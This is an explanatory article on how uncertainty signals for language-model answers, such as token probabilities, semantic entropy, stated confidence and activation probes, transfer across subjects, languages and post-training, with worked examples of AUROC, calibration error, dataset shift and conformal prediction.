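# How well model uncertainty signals transfer across subjects, languages and post-training

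## What an uncertainty signal is and how its transfer is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. An uncertainty signal is any number computed for a model's answer that should track how likely the answer is to be wrong. Examples are the probability the model assigned to its own words and the confidence it states when asked. A signal combined with a threshold is a detector. It flags an answer as probably wrong when the signal crosses the threshold, so that a person can check the answer or software can stop before acting on it.

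An uncertainty signal transfers if it still works on subjects or in languages it wasn't tested on, or after the developer updates the model. Most experiments on transfer use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The largest commercial systems are harder to study from outside, and their developers publish little on the topic. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported measuring whether confidence matches accuracy.

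### Four families of signal

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) divide uncertainty signals into nearly the same categories, though under different names: token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, stated confidence, and measurements of the model's internal activations.

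A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each, given everything before it. Write $p_1$ for the probability of the first token, $p_2$ for that of the second, and so on. The probability of a whole answer $y$, of $T$ tokens, to the question $x$ is their product:

$$p(y\mid x)=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_T$$

The product shrinks as the answer grows. At a probability of 0.95 per token, a 20-token answer gets 0.36 and a 100-token answer gets 0.006. Researchers therefore usually normalise for length, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes. The simplest way is to take the $T$-th root of the product, which gives 0.95 for both answers. Token probabilities need no extra computation or labelled answers. Anyone running an open-weight model can access them, but a commercial service may not provide them to its customers.

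Repeated sampling needs no such access. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines the self-consistency score as the share of samples that give the most common answer, so if seven of ten samples agree, the score is 0.7. A fuller measure is the entropy of the answer distribution, $H(Y\mid x)=-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x)$, which is zero when the model always gives the same answer. For free text, researchers often group the samples by meaning before computing the entropy. Drawing ten samples takes ten times the computation of drawing one.

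Another method is to ask the model how confident it is. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) separates confidence stated as a number ("80%") from confidence inferred from hedges such as "probably". Both work through an ordinary chat window. A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "true" as the score, so it requires access to token probabilities.

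A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, use a typical one. It takes a weighted average $\bar{\mathbf h}$ of the activations across layers, at the last token of the question or of the answer, and turns it into an estimated probability that the answer is right:

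$$\hat p=\sigma(\mathbf v^{\top}\bar{\mathbf h}+b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets $\mathbf v$, $b$ and the layer weights. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. But the operator needs access to the model's internals and, for training, a set of answers already marked right or wrong. $\mathbf v$ is learned entirely from those answers, which is why so much of the research on transfer concerns probes.

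The other families can produce a score without labelled answers. Relying on them as detectors still requires some labelled answers, because a sensible threshold depends on how right and wrong answers score.

### How a model changes between versions

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" (an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). All training after this stage is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to answer "Paris" instead. SFT continues next-token training on example questions and responses, normally computing the loss only on the response tokens.

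Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole responses. People compare answers to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described this method and applied it to GPT-3. Its labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that a simple cross-entropy loss on pairs of preferred and rejected answers can train the language model directly.

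When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, training does not need a model of human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. None of these preference or reward objectives includes a term for calibrated confidence, and preference training in particular can damage calibration.

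To find out which stage changed a signal, a researcher needs a copy of the model saved after each stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released such copies for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with the training data. For the 7-billion reasoning version, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives the size of each stage: about 2.3 million worked examples for SFT, 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for RLVR. Many newer models don't follow such a simple sequence. Lambert's book (November 2026 version) describes developers who train several specialist models with reinforcement learning and then distil them into one, such as the nine specialists used for the Chinese model Kimi K3. Results from models trained in a simple sequence apply only loosely to these models.

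### Ranking, calibration and error rates

An uncertainty signal can rank answers well even when its numbers are misleading or a threshold set on it no longer works, so ranking, the accuracy of the numbers and the performance of the threshold are measured separately.

Discrimination is how well the signal ranks wrong answers above right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score $u$ than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half:

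$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(u_{\text{wrong}}>u_{\text{right}})+\tfrac12\Pr(u_{\text{wrong}}=u_{\text{right}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI, and how confident they were. The confidence ratings of GPT-5.4-mini, the smallest of the four, ordered the messages with an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.69 to 0.90. Moving the threshold cannot correct a reversed ranking. Inverting the scores can, but labels are needed to detect the reversal.

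The prediction-rejection ratio, PRR, measures discrimination through its use. Sort $n$ answers from least to most uncertain, discard the most uncertain fraction $\alpha$, and average the quality $q$ of the rest. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) defines the resulting curve in this way. If $k$ answers are left and $q_{(i)}$ is the quality of the one in position $i$ of the sorted list, then

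$$Q(\alpha)=\frac{q_{(1)}+q_{(2)}+\cdots+q_{(k)}}{k}$$

The area under this curve, set against the areas for random discarding and for an oracle that always discards the worst answers first, gives

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{signal}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose five answers, ordered from least to most uncertain, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The wrong answer is the more uncertain one in five of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 0.83. Accuracy starts at 0.60 and becomes 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1 as answers are discarded one by one, most uncertain first. These five values average 0.80, compared with 0.87 for the oracle and 0.60 for random discarding, so the PRR is 0.75.

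With PRR, $q$ can be a grade instead of right or wrong, which suits summaries and translations. However, PRR values are not always comparable across papers. For instance, *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) computes PRR over only the first half of the curve, on the ground that hardly anyone would throw away more than half of a model's answers.

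Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy: answers given 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

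If a bin holds 100 answers at 90% confidence and 60 of them are right, its gap is 0.30. The result depends on the choice of bins, and there is a worse weakness. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% to every answer scores a perfect zero, although its confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad. The Brier score is harder to please. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

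$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

The constant 70% scores 0.21 here, and the only way to lower that is to give higher confidence to answers that are more often right. The Brier score therefore depends on both calibration and discrimination, and you can't tell from a change in the score alone which of them changed.

AUROC and ECE can differ sharply for the same signal, as Kyriakou and colleagues found when they tested Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on questions in Spanish. The length-normalised probability of the answer ranked well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its values were far too high, giving an ECE of 0.61. P(True) had a much better ECE of 0.19 but an AUROC of 0.30, which is worse than guessing. Its lower ECE is misleading because the model answered only 18% of the questions correctly, so a score near zero for almost every answer would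 produce an ECE of about that size. Kyriakou and colleagues also tested a baseline that used only the model's accuracy on the training questions. Its ECE, averaged over six languages, was 0.04, lower than that of their trained probe even in the language the probe was trained on.

Describing how a detector performs at its operator's chosen threshold requires the hit rate, which is the share of wrong answers it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of right answers it flags. AUROC and ECE don't provide either. Suppose wrong answers have a confidence of 0.3 and right ones 0.7, and the detector flags everything below 0.5. It flags every wrong answer and no right ones. If an update to the model then adds 0.25 to every score, AUROC is still 1, but the detector flags nothing. Psychologists make the same distinction between a judge's sensitivity and the judge's criterion, and Laubrock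 applies those terms to language models.

Something similar happens in the detection of AI-written text. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested a detector on subjects missing from its training data. The detector scored well on AUROC, but at a usable threshold it confidently marked most of the human-written text as machine-made.

### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ be the detector's input and let $y$ indicate whether the answer is right. Statisticians classify shifts in data by which part of the joint distribution of $x$ and $y$ changes.

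Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives the example of Twitter doubling its length limit in 2017. A program that classified opinions about politicians then had to classify longer tweets, although length did not change what made a tweet favourable. The same kind of shift could occur when a detector tuned on short questions is used on long ones. A well-fitted detector should in principle still work, but the new inputs often fall where the fitting data were sparse, and there the learned weights are little better than a guess.

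Prior shift is a change in $P(y)$, the share of right answers, while $P(x\mid y)$, the distribution of $x$ among right answers and among wrong answers, stays the same. The share of right answers can differ between languages. Qwen3 8B answered 26% of one set of questions correctly in English and 12% of the same questions in Japanese. Pure prior shift doesn't change AUROC, because AUROC compares a random wrong answer with a random right one. It can change calibration, and González and colleagues point out that a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated both before and after a prior shift.

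In concept shift, the relation between the signal and correctness changes. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found probes that worked on the data they were trained on but failed on other data, even though a new probe trained on that other data could still do well. The activations still contained information about correctness, but their relation to it appeared to have changed. This is not clear evidence of concept shift, because a probe trained on only one region of the inputs can fail in much the same way under covariate shift. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) reserve "concept shift" for cases where $P(x)$ does not change, and they considered the problem impossible to solve when $P(x)$ and the relation between inputs and labels change together. A new question set for a language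 model usually changes both.

### One detector in an easy and a hard subject

Prior shift alone is enough to make a detector unsafe. Suppose one flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, in every subject. In one subject the model is right 80% of the time, in another 30%. Per 1,000 answers:

| | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 300 |
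| Wrong answers | 200 | 700 |
| Right answers flagged | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 160 | 560 |
| **All flagged answers** | **240 (24%)** | **590 (59%)** |
| Right answers left unflagged | 720 | 270 |
| Wrong answers left unflagged | 40 | 140 |
| **Unflagged answers that are right** | **95%** | **66%** |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| PRR | 0.72 | 0.62 |

In the easy subject, one in 19 unflagged answers is wrong, compared with one in three in the hard subject. AUROC is 85% in both. If we pair each wrong answer with each right one, only the wrong answer is flagged in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs, and half of the 26% of ties brings the total to 85%, whatever share of the answers is wrong. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) prefers PRR because its normalisation makes it resilient to label imbalance. Here PRR, computed over the whole curve with ties broken at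 random, is lower in the hard subject, but it falls less than the accuracy of the unflagged answers.

This failure leaves a trace for anyone who looks, because the flagged share rises from 24% to 59%. That share is the hit rate times the proportion of wrong answers, $p$, plus the false-alarm rate times the rest. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{\text{flagged share}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{hit rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}=\frac{0.59-0.10}{0.80-0.10}=0.70$$

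which recovers the error rate in the hard subject without a single new label. Once the operator knows the new error rate, Bayes' theorem corrects the probabilities too, a procedure that *Shift Happens* (2021) describes. In the easy subject the odds that an unflagged answer is right are 720 to 40, or 18 to 1. The odds for answers in general have dropped from 4 to 1 to 3 to 7, a factor of about 0.107. Multiplying gives 1.93 to 1, which is the 66% in the table.

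All of this assumes that the hit rate and the false-alarm rate have not changed. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) shows that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish prior shift from covariate shift, and a given flagged share can have several causes. The share would also reach 59% if the model were still right 80% of the time but the detector had started to flag 54% of right answers. Then 90% of the unflagged answers would be right, and the main problem would be wasted checking.

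The flagged share can also stay the same while reliability falls sharply. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time and the hit rate falls from 80% to 30%, with false alarms still at 10%. Out of 1,000 answers, the detector flags 210 wrong ones and 30 right ones, or 24% of the total, the same share as in the easy subject. Of the 760 unflagged answers, 270 are right, or 36%. This is a silent failure, a loss of reliability that does not show in the measurement the operator is watching. Checking a small sample by hand would expose it, because about 19 of twenty unflagged answers would be right in the easy subject and only about seven would be right here.

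## Token probabilities and repeated sampling across subjects

Token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples rank answers much better in some subjects than in others, even though neither signal is fitted to labelled answers from a particular subject. A threshold that suits one subject often fails in another. In every subject, both signals miss mistakes that the model makes the same way every time.

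### From sequence probability to semantic entropy

The simplest signal is the length-normalised probability of the whole answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that normalisation has had some success in practice but little theoretical justification. Normalisation treats a long answer as no more uncertain than a short one, which may suit some subjects better than others.

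Sequence probability also combines uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its phrasing. A model can put nearly all its probability on one answer but divide it among a dozen ways of phrasing that answer. Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, removes the uncertainty about phrasing in three steps.

1. **Sample.** The model answers the same question ten times, with the usual randomness in its choice of tokens. The researchers also draw one answer with very little randomness and grade it as the model's actual answer.
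2. **Group by meaning.** A second language model judges whether one answer entails another, given the question. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. Each new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing group.
3. **Compute the entropy.** The probabilities of the answers in each group are added up and rescaled so that all the groups together sum to 1. With $P(C_i\mid x)$ for the resulting probability of group $C_i$,

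$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_i P(C_i\mid x)\log P(C_i\mid x)$$

If token probabilities are not available, the share of samples in each group can replace $P(C_i\mid x)$. Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version performs about as well.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, in ten different wordings. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The discrete semantic entropy, with natural logarithms, is

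$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.90$$

Without the grouping, the ten wordings would count as ten different answers and the entropy would be $\ln 10=2.30$, the maximum for ten samples. The full version also weights each answer by its probability. If each Canberra answer has a length-normalised probability of 0.9, each Sydney answer 0.6 and the Melbourne answer 0.5, the groups get 70%, 23% and 6% of the total, and the entropy falls to 0.77.

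| Meaning of the ten samples | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 Canberra | 0 |
| 6 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 0.90 |
| 10 different cities | 2.30 |
| 10 Sydney | 0 |

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and question set, covering trivia, biomedicine, Google queries and school mathematics. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for P(True). It stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across three model families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. But *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of only 0.67 for semantic entropy with Llama-3.1-8B, on six question sets that included multiple-choice tests.

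The right way to group sampled answers can depend on the subject. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable error. The exact day hardly matters there, but it could matter a great deal in a question about a legal deadline.

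An ambiguous question can produce high entropy even when a model has the relevant knowledge, because the model may give each of several acceptable answers. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2025) introduces two question sets with known answer probabilities and finds that current uncertainty estimators perform significantly worse on ambiguous data. A signal tested on trivia, where most questions have one answer, may therefore do worse in a subject where many questions are open to interpretation.

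### Mistakes that the model repeats

Entropy measures only how much the answers vary, so if a model is asked for the capital of Australia, ten samples of "Sydney" get the same score as ten samples of "Canberra". No change of subject or threshold can separate the two cases. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to wrong answers that change with the random seed, which they call confabulations. They exclude misconceptions learned from the training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and falsehoods a model produces in pursuit of a reward. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford statement (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes and that the most dangerous AI failures are confident and systematic.

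Token probabilities catch some of the mistakes that sampling misses, and the reverse is also true. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts errors by whether the samples agree and whether the model gives its tokens a high probability. The name comes from the initials of the four types:

| | Samples differ | Samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | Drift: sampling can detect it | Entrenched: neither signal can detect it |
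| **Low token probability** | Confabulation: both can detect it | Knotted: token probability can detect it |

One of Chauhan's worked examples shows how common entrenched errors can be. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, got 205 of 500 questions wrong on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Chauhan compared two signals, contradiction among samples and P(True), which here represents token-level confidence, and set each threshold to maximize the difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate. The contradiction measure flagged 142 of the wrong answers and P(True) flagged 147, with 119 flagged by both. Both signals missed 35 wrong answers, or 17%. Each also flagged about a fifth of the right answers.

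Chauhan also used SelfAware, a set of questions that have no known answer. Llama-3-8B gave a confident, repeated answer to 62% of them, and the grader marked 93% of its answers wrong. The AUROC of P(True) for GPT-4o fell from 0.68 on TriviaQA to 0.33 on SelfAware, which means that wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. The size of this drop is uncertain because the grader accepted a reply only if it contained a listed phrase, such as "I don't know". A sensible discussion in other words counted as an error, and only 47 of GPT-4o's 500 replies passed.

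Results also vary widely between ordinary question sets. Each cell in the next table gives two AUROCs, the first for a score derived from semantic entropy over five samples and the second for sequence probability. PopQA asks about people and things of varying fame, and HaluEval is a benchmark built around false answers.

| Question set | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.62 / 0.62 |
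| PopQA | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.59 / 0.75 | 0.72 / 0.66 |
| HaluEval | 0.64 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.53 |
| SelfAware | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.39 / 0.47 |

Which of the two signals works better can also change between datasets. For GPT-4o, semantic entropy performs slightly better on TriviaQA, while sequence probability performs far better on PopQA. Chauhan attributes the lower TriviaQA scores of the two larger models to a greater share of entrenched errors. This is plausible, because a model that knows more has fewer gaps in its knowledge, so its remaining errors may be mostly misconceptions. But the experiment includes only three models, each from a different company.

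One remedy is to use a second model, which may not make the same mistakes as the first. *Uncovering Confident Failures* (2025) adds a term for disagreement in meaning among several models of similar size. Chauhan instead asked other models to judge the answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, AUROC for Llama-3-8B on PopQA was 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the best signal from Llama itself. For GPT-4o's own answers on the same set, the best judge reached 0.74, below the 0.80 of the best token-probability signal. A second model seems to help most when it is stronger than the first, which isn't possible for an operator who already uses the strongest model available.

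### Thresholds set on one subject and used on another

An untrained signal becomes tied to a domain once an operator sets its threshold on labelled answers from one subject. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* measured the effect for 19 signals, of which 17 use no training on labelled answers. The researchers took every target hit rate $r^*$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, found the threshold that achieved it on 500 calibration answers, and measured the hit rate $r$ that this threshold gave on 1,000 test answers. The average recall error is the mean gap over the set $\mathcal R$ of targets:

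$$\mathrm{ARE}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r^*\in\mathcal R}|r^*-r|$$

An ARE of 0.10 means that an operator who aims to catch 80% of wrong answers should expect to miss that target by about ten percentage points. A detector that flagged everything regardless of the target would score 0.5. The results below are for Llama-3-8B, tested on TriviaQA with thresholds taken from TriviaQA itself, Natural Questions (another set of factual questions) or GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

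| Signal | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| Degree matrix | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

Eccentricity and the degree matrix both measure how similar the samples are, but the degree matrix lost far more accuracy when the threshold was set on mathematics. Stated confidence did badly even without a change of subject. Models tend to state only a few round numbers, which would make many target hit rates impossible to achieve.

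Only four of the 19 signals kept the error below 0.10 in every test, including those on GSM8K: semantic entropy, two versions of eccentricity, and MARS, which weights each token's probability by its importance to the answer. The error also depended on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, length-normalised probability had an error of 0.049 on TriviaQA when the threshold came from GSM8K, slightly less than the 0.055 when the threshold came from TriviaQA itself.

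These errors must come from a change in the scores of wrong answers, not from prior shift. The hit rate counts only wrong answers, so it would stay the same if the test subject simply had more of them. The method described earlier for recovering the error rate from the flagged share assumes that these scores don't change, so it can't be trusted when the threshold comes from a very different subject.

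Changing the prompt can also weaken a signal within a single subject. When the researchers told the models to answer confidently and without hesitation, PRR fell for many signals, and it fell most for GPT-4o-mini's probability-based signals. Typos and earlier conversation turns did little harm to most signals.

A smaller comparison appears to show that different signals suit familiar and unfamiliar material. Wang, Moktar and colleagues (*Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, 2025) tested twelve signals on Llama-2-7b-chat, using two question sets of a familiar kind and a third, ALCUNA, about invented entities that could not have been in the training data. They conclude that token probabilities work best on familiar material, and that P(True) and density measures, which are based on how far an answer's activations lie from a reference set, are better on unfamiliar material.

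The study's conclusion rests on grades from another language model, Gemma, and its own human grades contradict it. With human grades on ALCUNA, mean token entropy, a probability-based signal, had the highest PRR of all at 0.71, while P(True) and one of the density measures had only 0.33. The PRR of sequence probability was 0.51 with human grades, 0.11 with the model Vicuna as grader and −0.37 with Gemma. Because the study used only one unfamiliar question set and its graders disagreed this much, it is weak evidence for choosing a signal by how familiar the material is. It does show that a signal can appear to fail on a new subject because the automatic grader has failed there.

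### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead sets the threshold so that the set of answers it returns contains the right one at a rate the operator chooses, such as 90%. For a multiple-choice question, each option's score can be 1 minus the probability that the model gives it. With 99 calibration questions whose answers are known, the operator computes the right option's score for each question, sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. If that score is 0.85, every later set contains all the options with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives its top three options probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10, the set contains the first two.

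If a new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the score of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. In general, if $\alpha$ is the error rate the operator accepts, the set $C$ satisfies

$$\Pr\bigl(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $X_{n+1}$ is the new question and $Y_{n+1}$ its right answer. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate and its probabilities are badly calibrated, although the sets then get larger. It is an average over all questions, so coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, can be 98% on easy questions and 70% on hard ones.

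The argument assumes that the calibration and test questions are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. A change of subject breaks this assumption. If the model gives right answers a high probability in the calibration subject, the threshold will be strict, and in a harder subject many right answers will fall outside the set.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, try to repair the threshold without labelled answers from the new subject. They do need a batch of its questions. An embedding model turns each question into a vector of 384 numbers, and a classifier learns to tell the calibration questions from the new ones. If the classifier gives calibration question $i$ a probability $\hat p_i$ of coming from the new subject, and the two batches are of equal size, the question gets the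 weight

$$w_i=\frac{\hat p_i}{1-\hat p_i}$$

A calibration question that the classifier places in the new subject with 75% probability thus gets a weight of 3, and one at 25% gets a third. With $S_i$ for the score of the right option on question $i$, the threshold becomes the smallest $q$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i\le q}w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j+\lambda}\ge 1-\alpha$$

The constant $\lambda$ makes the sets more cautious. Earlier weighted methods use the new question's weight in place of $\lambda$, and that weight can be so large that the set includes every option. Lin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to the largest calibration weight. When all the weights are 1, the procedure is the same as ordinary conformal prediction. The sets grow when a few calibration questions hold most of the weight, because there is then little relevant evidence. At a 90% target, the set will include every option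 if the calibration data are worth fewer than nine equally weighted questions.

The 90% guarantee no longer fully holds when the subject changes. Coverage can fall below the target by an amount that depends on how differently the right answers score in the two subjects, which can't be measured without labels from the new subject. Reweighting corrects for covariate shift, a change in the mix of questions, but it can't correct for a model that does worse in the new subject on questions with the same embeddings as the old ones.

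Lin and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 17 subjects and six options per question. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another for all 272 ordered pairs, using 16 open-weight models and a 90% coverage target. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had some pairs with coverage well below 90%, and several had a median below 90%. Reweighting raised the median for all 16 models and left fewer pairs short of the target, with modestly larger prediction sets. It raised coverage most for the pairs furthest below 90% and changed little where coverage was already adequate. The main comparison was with ordinary conformal prediction alone, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall a simpler fix, such as aiming for 95% from the start, would have removed.

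### Swings in uncertainty over a dialogue

Deng and colleagues look for a signal whose pattern stays the same when the subject changes. Their method, SpikeScore, continues the conversation after the model's first answer. Nineteen follow-up prompts lead the model through a simulated dialogue of 20 turns, and another signal scores each turn, giving $S_1,\dots,S_{20}$. SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in that sequence:

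$$\max_k\,|S_{k+1}-2S_k+S_{k-1}|$$

SpikeScore is zero for a steady rise from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4, and 1.2 for a jump from 0.3 to 0.9 and back to 0.3. The idea is that a model tends to contradict itself and reverse its position when questioned about a false answer, but makes only small corrections when questioned about a true one. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the average SpikeScore was more than twice as high after wrong answers as after right ones.

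The default version is not free of labels, because it scores the turns with a probe called SAPLMA. Deng and colleagues trained the probe on one of six question sets, covering trivia, common sense, reading and mathematics, tested it on the other five, and repeated this for each set. The table gives the average AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Trained on labelled answers? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
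| SAPLMA on the first answer only | Yes | 0.576 |
| Perplexity (from token probabilities), first answer only | No | 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.670 |
| SpikeScore with perplexity | No | 0.716 |
| SpikeScore with a reasoning score | No | 0.760 |
| SpikeScore with SAPLMA | Yes | 0.786 |

Most of the improvement over semantic entropy does not need labels. The best untrained version reached 0.760, and the trained probe added less than 0.03. Outside its own domain, the probe's output on the first answer was barely better than chance, but the change in that output over the dialogue transferred much better. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the advantage over ICR Probe, the best rival and a method designed for transfer, was only 0.001.

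Deng and colleagues also derive a lower bound of 0.775 on the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher SpikeScore than a right one. The bound assumes limits on the means and spreads of the scores that they observed in these same six question sets, so it is not guaranteed to hold for other question sets. It also applies to the five test sets pooled together. When they measured each test set separately and averaged the results, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was as low as 0.745, when the probe was trained on common-sense questions.

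SpikeScore takes longer to run than semantic entropy because each of its 20 turns has to wait for the one before, whereas semantic entropy's ten samples can run in parallel. The results are AUROC values, which don't show whether one threshold would work in every subject. A misconception that the model repeats with steady confidence through all 20 turns would produce no spike.

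## Truth probes across kinds of true and false statement

Token probabilities and repeated samples can't reveal a falsehood that a model generates with high confidence every time. Researchers train a truth probe on the model's activations for statements labelled true or false. The probe might detect such a falsehood if the activations differ between true and false statements even when the model's output is equally confident for both. It can't detect a misconception that the model has fully learned, because the model presumably represents that misconception as true.

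Most truth probes are linear. They score an activation vector $\mathbf h$ by $\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf h$, and researchers call $\mathbf w$ a truth direction. The hyperplane where the score is zero separates statements classed as true from those classed as false. If a model represented truth along one direction for every subject, a probe trained on geography would also work on medicine. Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether such a direction exists. Most of their experiments use statements written for the experiment. Probes that predict errors in a model's own answers raise further problems.

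### Early probes and negated sentences

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network on five subjects, tested it on the sixth, and got good accuracy. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that a linear probe was enough and that it worked across topics and sentence structures.

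Next-token training could plausibly produce such a direction because a text with one false statement is more likely to contain others, so tracking whether the text has been accurate so far helps predict the next token. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reproduces this in a one-layer toy model. Each training sequence contains two facts, which are either both correct or both filled in at random. The model develops a linear truth direction and uses it to adjust its confidence in the second fact according to whether the first was true.

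Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with Meta's LLaMA 30B and then negated the test sentences, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At one layer, probes trained on other subjects classified 81% of the original scientific statements correctly, but only 37% of the negated ones. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature correlated with truth in the training data. A probe that responded to familiar pairings, such as "earth" with "orbits the sun", would fail in this way.

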